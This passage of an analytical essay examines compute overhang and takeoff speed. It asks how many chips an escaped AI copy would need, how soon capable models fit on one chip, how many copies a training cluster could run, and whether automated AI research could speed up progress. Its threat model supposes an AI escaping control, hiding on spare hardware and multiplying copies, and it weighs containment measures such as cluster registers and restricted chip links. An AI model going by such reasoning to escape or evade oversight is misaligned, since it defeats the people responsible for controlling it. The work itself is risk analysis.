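*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. Such estimates mainly concern training, but an escaped copy only has to run, so the falling cost of running a model at a given level of ability is more relevant.

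The highest estimate of how fast AI costs are falling comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. A model from early 2025 cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science, while a model released less than 18 months later did as well for 0.04 cents. The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competition forces prices down. If so, part of the early fall in price does not reflect a fall in the hardware needed.

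Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributes this to a mixture of market forces, better hardware and better algorithms, and estimates that algorithms alone account for about threefold a year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is also five- to tenfold. In its example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with an OpenAI model in April 2025 and five million with another in December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

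Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is the main dissenter. Zhu built a quality-adjusted price index for the whole market and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason. The index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, though. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the measured fall.

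Zhu's figure is lower partly because it describes what the market charges across many models, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. The cheapest model is the better guide for an escaped AI, which would have good reason to look for it. Zhu's result about completed tasks is still relevant because a model that has to think for longer gets less done on each chip. An escaped AI that had to do this would work more slowly, but it would not need more hardware to run.

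These prices don't directly measure how many chips one copy needs. A cloud company can spread the expense of each reading of the weights over hundreds of users, while an escaped copy running alone can't. A model that uses fewer tokens costs less to run but takes up just as much memory. The number of weights is a more direct measure, and Epoch AI's figures allow a comparison. On a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous chatbots, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,275. Gemma 2, which Google released a year later with 27 billion weights, scored 1,286. If GPT-4 does have 1.8 trillion weights, the number needed for that score fell 67-fold in a year. This is only one case, and votes on chatbot answers are a loose test of ability, but it suggests that memory needs can fall at least as quickly as prices.

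In the same data, the best models that could run on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. In July 2025, for instance, a 32-billion-weight model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% on the doctoral-level science test, one point below OpenAI's o1 of December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Its data stop in August 2025, and the best models have since taken on much longer and more complicated work, where small models may not keep up as well.

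Open-weight models of any size are behind by a similar interval in computer security, the skill an AI would most need to break into other machines. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone with a suitable server can download GLM-5.3, so nobody needs to steal or shelter it.

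### From 72 chips to one

A simple calculation shows how long a hardware limit might last. Suppose that a model needs N chips when it first appears, and that the number required for the same capability falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it needs N/f^t chips. Setting this equal to one gives

t = ln(N) ÷ ln(f).

Suppose a model fills a 72-chip rack. If the hardware needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, an equally capable model will fit on one chip after ln(72) ÷ ln(6) = 2.4 years. At threefold a year, this takes 3.9 years. The table also covers larger models and two other rates, the twofold fall in Zhu's index and the 13-fold fall that Roodman and Bye measured.

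| Yearly fall in chips needed | From 72 chips | From 1,000 chips | From 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.2 years | 10.0 years | 16.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.4 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 13-fold | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |

Making a model larger only briefly delays the point at which it can run on a single chip. A model that needs 100,000 chips needs about 1,400 times as many as one that needs 72, but if the number required falls sixfold each year, the larger model reaches a single chip only four years later than the smaller one. The rate of decline matters more, and nobody knows whether any of these rates would hold for so long. The slowdown that Roodman and Bye found is a reason to prefer the longer estimates. Some abilities may also require a minimum model size, whatever method is used.

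The formula describes a level of capability, so it does not imply that an escaped model's own weights will shrink over time. Someone has to compress them or train a smaller model to do the same things, and training takes far more compute than an escaped model with eight chips has. But the escaped model could wait for others to publish better methods and adopt them, or use a small open-weight model for some of its tasks. It is unclear whether a smaller successor would share the original's goals. If it did not, the danger would come from a new AI, and tracking down the original would not remove that danger.

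This weakens the case for building sooner, because an AI built early can still be running when equally capable models need far less hardware. Suppose that developers build the 72-chip AI at the start of 2027 and the number of chips needed falls sixfold a year. By the middle of 2029, an equally capable model fits on one chip. If they waited until 2030 while methods kept improving, the AI could fit on one chip from the start. Building early gains about two and a half years in which a copy needs more than one chip, but it also exposes the world to that AI three years earlier. A copy that survives until 2030 has the same hardware available to it as one built then. If the early AI can do useful AI research, it may also shorten those two and a half years.

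A register of large clusters would be useful at first but would miss more and more of the places where a copy could run. To stay useful, it would have to cover small servers and then individual chips, which are much harder to count.

### Could special hardware keep the limit in place?

One reply is that developers could choose to keep powerful AI large. They could design models around chips that exist only in a few guarded data centres, so that the models would run extremely slowly anywhere else. Manufacturers could also omit the parts that link chips together from the cards they sell to the public. These cards would still work for games or for controlling a robot, but they would be useless in a cluster.

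Restricting links would work while a dangerous model needed more than one card. In the 72-chip example, that is two to four years, or less if manufacturers keep adding memory to each card. The millions of chips that companies have already bought would keep their links. Specialised designs might work for longer, because a thief would have to rebuild the model for ordinary chips. But companies would have to accept the cost of hardware that suits only one kind of model, and resist moving to cheaper, more flexible designs. The falling prices suggest that competition pushes them hard towards those designs. Governments could probably extend the limit by a few years if they enforced it, and by less if they left it to the companies.

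People usually cite the human brain as evidence that no such limit can last forever. It weighs little more than a kilogram and runs on about 20 watts, compared with 700 watts for a single H100, so human-level intelligence does not physically require a data centre. The brain is weaker evidence about what the chips people already own can do, because it is built quite differently and evolution had a very long time to refine it. One participant in the online debates thought that electronic hardware as efficient as a brain was about 30 years away, even if chips kept improving at their historical rate.

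He also estimated that matching a brain might take the memory of 800 H100s, or 64 terabytes. An old gaming card has eight gigabytes, so software would have to cut the memory needed 8,000-fold to fit such an AI on one, which he doubted was possible. His opponent replied that the first AGI will be a rushed design that nobody fully understands, so later AIs could find far more efficient designs. By the formula above, an 8,000-fold reduction would take five years at sixfold a year and a little over eight at threefold. Both men were arguing about reductions well beyond the evidence, since the largest in the Epoch AI comparison was 67-fold.

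## Would an AI built sooner find less spare hardware?

An escaped AI could hide only where there are enough chips to run one copy, and it could make more copies only if it could get more chips. The argument that an early AI would find few spare chips goes back to a 2010 conference talk.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a forecast that several well-known AI researchers had made in different forms. The forecast was that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, programmers would probably write human-level software for them within another two decades, and so human-level AI would exist before 2060. Critics mostly attacked the step from hardware to software, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think. In his blog post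 about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg works out what each side should expect to happen after the first human-level AI.

Suppose hardware is the bottleneck, so that researchers know roughly how to build the AI but are waiting for a big enough computer. They succeed as soon as they can afford a machine that is just big enough, so the first AI takes up nearly all of it and leaves little room for a second copy. Any expansion then has to wait for new chips, which improve at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

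If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. By the time they find those ideas, a computer able to run a human-level AI may be cheap and common. The developers can then run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version, and use them to improve AI. The breakthrough might also follow years of disappointing results, so few governments or companies would be ready for it.

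Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early transition that starts gradually, while pessimists should expect a late, very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition.

He leaned towards the view that software was the bottleneck. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. One explanation is that research has to happen in sequence, because people need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If so, ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years.

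That explanation also weakens the prediction of a sharp transition. If adding researchers does so little for AI progress, suddenly adding artificial researchers should also do little. Running each copy faster would help with work that must be done in sequence, but only until the copies were waiting for experiments to finish. Spare hardware would still make an escaped AI harder to contain, because the AI could run more copies of itself.

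A late but smooth transition is also easier to imagine than Sandberg suggested. Human-level AI may need much more hardware than people expected in 2010, or chips may stop improving. Developers can also use extra chips to make up for worse algorithms. If they do, the first human-level AI would take up most of their hardware whenever it arrived. Large language models have developed more like this, with developers adding chips and improving algorithms at the same time. The 2010 conclusion is most convincing if more hardware is nearly useless until someone makes a particular discovery.

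Sandberg suggested preparing institutions for a late breakthrough rather than racing to build AI sooner. He also raised the possibility of slowing Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want to. Another option was to remove the software bottleneck early, but he presumed this was very hard because otherwise somebody would already have done it. He also considered speeding up brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into a computer), but pointed out that emulations could also arrive late, when there was spare hardware.

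### What a delay adds

If the world's compute doubles every d months, a delay of t months multiplies it by 2^(t/d). Epoch AI found a doubling time of about nine months for new chips since 2024. At that rate, a five-year delay multiplies compute by about 100. If the delay affects only the software, and each copy of the AI needs a fixed amount of hardware, the world will have enough hardware to run about 100 times as many copies.

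| Doubling time of compute | Two-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 6-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| One year | 4-fold | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Two years | 2-fold | 6-fold | 32-fold |

The bottom row is closest to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. Under Moore's law alone, a five-year delay would bring a sixfold increase, so the boom in chip production has made their argument much stronger than it was in 2010. It could weaken again if the boom ends. The ten-year figure in the top row would require companies to keep expanding at the present rate until they had 10,000 times as much compute, which seems unlikely.

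### From Bostrom to Altman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave spare hardware a place in a broader theory of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group's guide to the book, gives his basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project might expand its AI by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Bostrom expected going from human-level AI to superintelligence to take between minutes and years, although he did not rule out decades.

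Bostrom also judged that faster progress in hardware would be bad on balance, at least for humanity's long-run prospects. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he thought it would bring AI sooner, let people build it by brute force with less understanding, and leave a larger overhang. People would then have less time to respond and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI could access. Cheap hardware would also help small projects, which might care less about safety. One possible benefit was that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that a single project ends up in charge, with no rivals to race against.

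A participant in the reading group doubted that there would be much spare hardware. If hardware is cheap and makes an AI better, developers will already have bought it while their AI was below human level. Another participant suggested two ways that spare hardware could still exist. The hardware might be useless until someone finds the right algorithm, but then the algorithm rather than the spare hardware would explain the sudden change. Or a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for machines that its developers could not afford. This is plausible for a few people with little money but less so for a project with a government's budget, and the leading AI companies are now much closer to the latter.

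In 2023, Sam Altman cited the risk of an overhang as a reason to build AGI early. He described four possible futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought soon and slow was the safest combination. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes him as saying that short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and likely to leave less spare compute. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

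Shulman and Sandberg argue that building AI later would leave more spare compute, but this fits awkwardly with the way OpenAI builds AI. A company that expects to reach AGI by training ever larger models falls under the part of their argument where hardware limits progress. If it fails to reach AGI by 2030 because it needs more chips, it will need the chips that arrive by 2035 for AGI, so they won't be spare. Waiting creates spare compute mainly when developers could build AGI but choose not to, or when an unexpected idea makes existing hardware far more useful.

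One reader of Altman's essay thought that short timelines might make it easier for companies to coordinate, but only if they were trying to. He thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and intensified the race, and the profit motive made him suspicious of the stated reasons for it.

In an online forum discussion, one participant made a related argument for moving quickly. He argued that faster AI progress now tends to slow progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements and start large training runs sooner. In his example, developers bring today's progress forward by one year, but powerful AI arrives only half a year earlier because it also depends on chips, investment and trained staff, which take time to build up. People lose a year now and get half a year back later, which makes up for the loss if later time is worth twice as much as time now.

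Even he thought that speeding up AI had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. There is little evidence for his mechanism. Another participant described a preliminary look at past technologies, in which a large advance did not seem to change the rate of progress afterwards. If AI follows the same pattern, speeding it up now would not slow it later, so the lost time would not be recovered. But the data were limited and probably incomplete, and nobody had analysed them rigorously.

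### Would more chips defeat the purpose?

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objected that this would enlarge the overhang he had warned about a year earlier. Adding even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's global spending on chip-making equipment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the plan destroyed "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy". In 2025 OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

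Some defenders of the plan argued that chips create an overhang only while they are idle. If developers use every new chip immediately, they see what slightly larger models can do before anyone builds much larger ones. One defender, who worked on AI chips, added that hardware designed for today's models might be unable to run a very different kind of AI. An opponent replied that if a shortage of chips is what prevents dangerous AI, anyone who wants a slow takeoff should let the shortage last as long as possible.

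The opponent has the stronger case here. A chip that serves customers today can later run copies of a more powerful model, provided the model is of a similar kind. More chip factories in more countries would also make chips harder to track. Altman's conduct did not fit his argument, which is a reason to distrust his use of it. This doesn't refute the argument, because someone could consistently want AGI early and oppose expanding chip production.

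### How many copies can a training cluster run?

Shulman and Sandberg's hardware argument assumes that a project able to build a human-level AI can run only about one copy of it. Today, a project with enough compute to train a model can run many copies of it, because training takes far more compute than running a copy.

Let N be the number of weights in a model and D the number of tokens it is trained on. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Training also involves calculating how to change each weight, which takes about another 4N operations per token. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND in total.

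If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. A copy that produces s tokens a second needs 2Ns operations a second. Once training is over, the number of copies that the same cluster can run is therefore

(6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2Ns) = 3D ÷ (Ts).

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and that each copy produces 50 tokens a second. The cluster can then run

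3 × 30 trillion ÷ (7.8 million × 50) ≈ 230,000 copies.

The number of copies a developer can run on its training cluster does not depend on the model's size. If the first AGI has ten times as many weights, each copy takes ten times as much compute to run, but the developer also needs a cluster ten times as powerful to train it in the same 90 days. A huge first model would still be hard to host elsewhere.

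The calculation assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training one, but they spend more of their time waiting for memory when they generate text. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed when generating text. If we take a round 40% for training as an illustration, the cluster could run between 29,000 and 174,000 copies. Companies can recover some of the loss by running models with less precise arithmetic than they use in training.

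A check against a real cluster gives a similar answer. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates that Meta's cluster could run 1.2 million copies of a model with 70 billion weights. This is much higher than 230,000 because the cluster was far larger than it needed to be to train a model of that size in 90 days. Meta was also training a model with 400 billion weights at the time. If speed falls in proportion to size, the same GPUs could run about 210,000 copies of the larger model.

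The surplus would be much smaller if an AI had to generate a great deal of text to do human-level work. The cluster in the example can produce about 11.6 million tokens a second. If each AI needed 50,000 tokens a second instead of 50, the cluster could run about 230 of them. One reader of *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 estimate of how many AGIs there would be at first, thought developers would reach the first transformative AI by using every available trick, including running millions of copies of a weaker model together. The system would then take up all their hardware. Another reader replied that such a wasteful system would quickly find ways to make itself more efficient. If so, the shortage might last only hours or days.

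After a five-year delay, developers would have 100 times as much compute and would probably train a larger model on more data. If they increased both model size and data tenfold, the formula gives 2.3 million copies, each larger and presumably more capable than the original. If they only needed the original model, they could run 23 million copies of it. An AI built sooner would therefore have room for 10 to 100 times fewer copies, but it could still run 230,000.

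Building sooner is therefore useful only if 230,000 copies are much less dangerous than a few million, and 230,000 may already be dangerous enough. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so the copies would outnumber the staff 23 to one. The copies could also share what they learned, because developers can train one copy on something new and send the change to all the others. But a large group of copies may not be much cleverer than one of them.

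### The dispute over "Counting AGIs"

*Counting AGIs*, a paper written for a course on AI governance, estimates how many AGIs could run by dividing the compute available by the compute one AGI needs. It begins with three earlier estimates. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, calculated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the hardware that trained it, at ten tokens a second each. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents.

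The formula above reproduces Davidson's figure. He assumed 115 days of training and a model with 500 billion weights, which by his rule of thumb would need ten trillion tokens of data. The formula then gives 3 × 10 trillion ÷ (9.9 million × 10), or about 300,000. *Counting AGIs* gives training compute as 2ND, but Davidson's 500 billion weights fit his estimate of GPT-4's training compute only if the formula for training compute is 6ND. He expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each GPT generation because the training data would grow tenfold, which also agrees with the formula above.

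*Counting AGIs* then makes its own estimates by several methods. The table applies three of them to an AGI that takes about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, roughly the most that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. Where a method uses tokens, ten tokens a second count as one AGI.

| Assumption | Calculation | Number of AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| A token costs no more compute than with GPT-4 | 9 million tokens a second × 10,000 ÷ 10 | 9 billion |
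| Each AGI needs as much compute as a human brain | 2.3 × 10²² operations a second ÷ 10¹⁵ | 23 million |
| A model 100 times as large as GPT-4 runs 100 times more slowly on each chip | 102 million H100s × 2.56 tokens a second ÷ 10 | 26 million |

The first row is much higher because it assumes that a model could take 10,000 times as much compute to train and no more to run. Part of the evidence for this is that OpenAI's prices did not rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one pair of models is weak support for such a long extrapolation. *Counting AGIs* combines all its methods and concludes that the initial number would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions.

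Epoch AI's estimate of how many human workers GPT-5 is equivalent to depends heavily on the definition of one worker. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks perhaps 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. But on software tasks the model used between 800,000 and eight million tokens to do a day's human work, which lowers the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on seven million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and counted only the tasks that the model could do. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute gives just 100,000.

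The main dispute about *Counting AGIs* was over which computers to count. The paper counted the training cluster and sometimes the rest of the developer's hardware. One reader thought it should count most of the world's compute, because the AGI might escape, someone might leak it, or its owner might earn enough from it to outbid every other customer for cloud computers. If the training cluster holds 1% of the world's suitable compute, counting all of that compute raises the estimate from 230,000 copies to 23 million.

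Another reader replied that long contracts already tie up much of that compute, and that a company able to outbid the whole world would already have transformed the economy. The authors added that an AGI of barely human ability would be less likely to escape than a superintelligence. The first reader accepted that the AGI might run only on its developer's machines for a while. He doubted that this would make much difference, because the company would have to use the time to protect the world against later AIs, which he thought would be extremely hard even with millions of obedient AGIs.

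The larger figure is an upper limit on what an escaped AI could use, because it would have to take most of those computers from companies that are already using them. PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under-appreciated says Google AI Studio lead* reported in 2026 the lead's guess that the gap between supply and demand for computing power was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. A shortage like this leaves few machines idle, but the owner of a large data centre could still switch it to a more profitable AI.

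### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scarce hardware would not keep change gradual, because intelligence probably has thresholds. Intelligence rose from chimpanzee to human level without a sudden break, but quickly by the standards of evolution, and other animals could not adapt. An AI that took up a large share of the world's compute might likewise be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs that were smarter than people and thought thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares see plenty of room for such improvements because a person uses far less energy than a data centre.

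A defender of building sooner can answer part of this objection. New chip designs are of little use until factories make the chips, which takes time. Better algorithms can run on existing chips immediately, but fewer chips still mean fewer copies. Suppose a discovery lets an AI run on a thousandth of the hardware it needed before. An early AI with hardware for ten copies could then run 10,000, while a later one with hardware for 1,000 could run a million. The defender still has to explain why people could cope with 10,000 superhuman AIs but not with a million.

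Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the training surplus, and the figures above support them. The defender can still argue that an early surplus is smaller than a late one. A developer could also refuse to fill its training cluster with copies, but it would give up a great deal of money while its competitors caught up.

Yudkowsky and Soares's most basic objection is that companies grow AIs instead of designing them. Developers do not write an AI's goals, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its developers want. Growing more AIs as early as possible does not solve this problem. They add that alignment research has to happen in sequence. Sandberg suspected the same of AI research in general. If they are right, a crash programme with thousands of researchers during takeoff could not make up for the years lost by building AI early.

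*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* offers the defender a reply. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can use the older one to help align the newer one, and checking alignment research is easier than doing it. Scarce hardware would help by keeping the steps small. But one reader objected that people may lose the ability to check the work once the AI is smarter than they are. The reply also assumes that the early models are trustworthy enough to help, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

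Another reader of the same paper tried to weigh the two positions with invented probabilities. In one world, takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so humanity has no chance of surviving if companies accelerate and a 1% chance if they don't. In the other, spare hardware matters and alignment is only tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, humanity has a 25% chance of surviving if companies accelerate and a 3% chance if they don't.

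That result depends on assuming that extra time barely helps in the first world. If extra time raised the chance of survival there to 50% instead of 1%, holding back would be the better choice, with a 27.5% chance of survival overall, even though acceleration would still help just as much in the world where spare hardware matters.

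## Can AI capabilities jump without new hardware?

An AI built early would have fewer chips to spread to, but better software could make it far more capable on the chips it already had. If software can improve that much within months, building AI early does not guarantee a slow transition.

### When AI does the research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes how AI capabilities could jump without new hardware. The paper, published by the research organisation Forethought, imagines an AI company with a system that can do all of its researchers' work. The company could run far more of these automated researchers than it has employees. The automated researchers would find better algorithms, which would make their successors more capable or more efficient, and those successors would find further improvements sooner.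 Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Ordinary improvements that feed back into research would be enough to cause one, without any single dramatic discovery.

Working against this is the tendency of researchers to find the easy improvements first. A number called r, the returns to software research, tells us which force is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as good provides twice as much research effort. The next doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but twice as much effort is available, so it takes

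2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long.

| r | Effort for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times |

Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, the automated researchers still speed up progress at first, but each doubling then takes longer than the one before.

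To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. They judged that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months. If research effort doubled every year (a round number for illustration), software doubled twice for each doubling of effort, and r would be 2. The real estimate needs adjusting because human researchers also had more compute each year, and automated ones might not. Tom Davidson and a colleague made these adjustments in Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

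### Three years of progress in one

The follow-up simulates what happens once a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much mental labour on the same chips. It assumes that software would at first improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median estimate of 8. If r stayed at 2 and the first doubling took a month, the doublings would shorten so quickly that software would become infinitely good in under four months. The simulation therefore lowers r as software approaches a limit, set between a million and ten million billion times its starting efficiency.

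On these assumptions, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress does. The chance of three years of progress in four months is about 40%. A year of progress here means what a year brought at the recent pace, with better chips and better software both contributing. For scale, Forethought points out that three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

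This 60% is a separate estimate from the 60% chance that r is above 1, because such a fast year does not require software progress to keep accelerating. The simulation assumes that software supplied half of recent progress. If software improves eight times as fast for a year, without speeding up further, it makes eight years of software progress, which is equivalent to four years of overall progress. Someone who thinks r is exactly 1 should therefore still expect a very fast year, unless they also doubt the eightfold speed-up.

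The estimated speed-up is uncertain. One of its main sources is a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for overall progress ranged from twofold to 20-fold. Forethought describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put much faith in the specific numbers. It also assumes that nobody stops to check whether each new AI is safe, so the modeled progress is too fast if companies are careful. The assumption that the company gets no more chips makes the modeled progress too slow.

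### Do experiments need more chips?

Researchers have to train models with an algorithm to find out whether it works, and that takes compute. If a company gets 900 times as much labour but no more chips, each automated researcher has about a thousandth of the compute that a human researcher had. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, most of the new researchers will be waiting for compute.

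Forethought's model only partly accounts for how limited compute could hold back research. It raises labour and compute each to a power below one, then multiplies them. If both powers are a half, 900 times as much labour with the same compute gives 30 times as much research. The formula assumes that more labour always helps, however little compute there is. Sceptics deny this, and Forethought acknowledges that the assumption is important.

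Eth and Davidson reply that the amount of compute an experiment needs is not fixed. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for the next experiment, and automated researchers could choose their experiments better, make fewer mistakes and try ideas on small models first. They respond similarly to the objection that every new generation of AI takes months to train, arguing that training runs could get shorter as algorithms improve. AI researchers interviewed for another forecast, *AI 2027*, thought that with a tenth of the compute their progress would be only 40% slower. That supports the reply, although people may not be good at guessing how they would work under conditions they have never faced.

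Small experiments are useful only if they show what will happen in large models, but many improvements have little effect until they are used at large scale. If past software progress depended on ever larger training runs, it would have been slower on a fixed stock of chips, and estimates of r based on that progress are too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms against those of a few months earlier, and training runs do not grow much in that time. He is guessing about what companies measure, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

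*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the sceptics some support. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the whole period, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times per year, which is much slower than most estimates for leading models. Patel and Han suggest that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible at all. That kind of progress would add little to an explosion on fixed hardware. However, choosing better text mostly means trying many options and measuring the results, which automated researchers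 should be good at.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth is an unusual claim that needs very good evidence, and that what we know about research counts against it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a process that speeds up in most places is still held back by its slowest step, and that physical limits eventually stop improvements in hardware. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it, as when exponential growth in computing power brings only steady gains at chess or weather forecasting.

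r can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Semiconductors are the standard example. By the 2010s, doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is about four doublings of research effort. Density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, or about five times per doubling of effort, so r for chips was around five.

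Thorstad's argument about resources and intelligence is harder to answer. Software that is a million times as efficient need not make an AI a million times as clever, which is a good reason to distrust predictions of unlimited intelligence. The argument is weaker against the claim that three years of progress could happen in one, because Forethought assumes only that each doubling of efficiency will bring the same improvement as recent doublings have. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two other sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would go beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. By Forethought's conversion, that is about a year of ordinary progress. If they are right, the people trying to contain AI would face a few difficult months instead of a transformation, though that could be long enough for an AI to escape.

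### What OpenAI's records show

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that bear on whether AI progress can suddenly speed up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at this kind of prediction. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

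In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead.

These small numbers seem to matter a great deal. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when loss reached about 0.76, and solutions then began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks research on AI itself could speed up in a similar way as soon as 2027. He expects that more new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*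 (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models is already at 0.732. Getting from there to that range would take two and a half to four months at the new rate, compared with one and a half to nearly two and a half years at the old rate.

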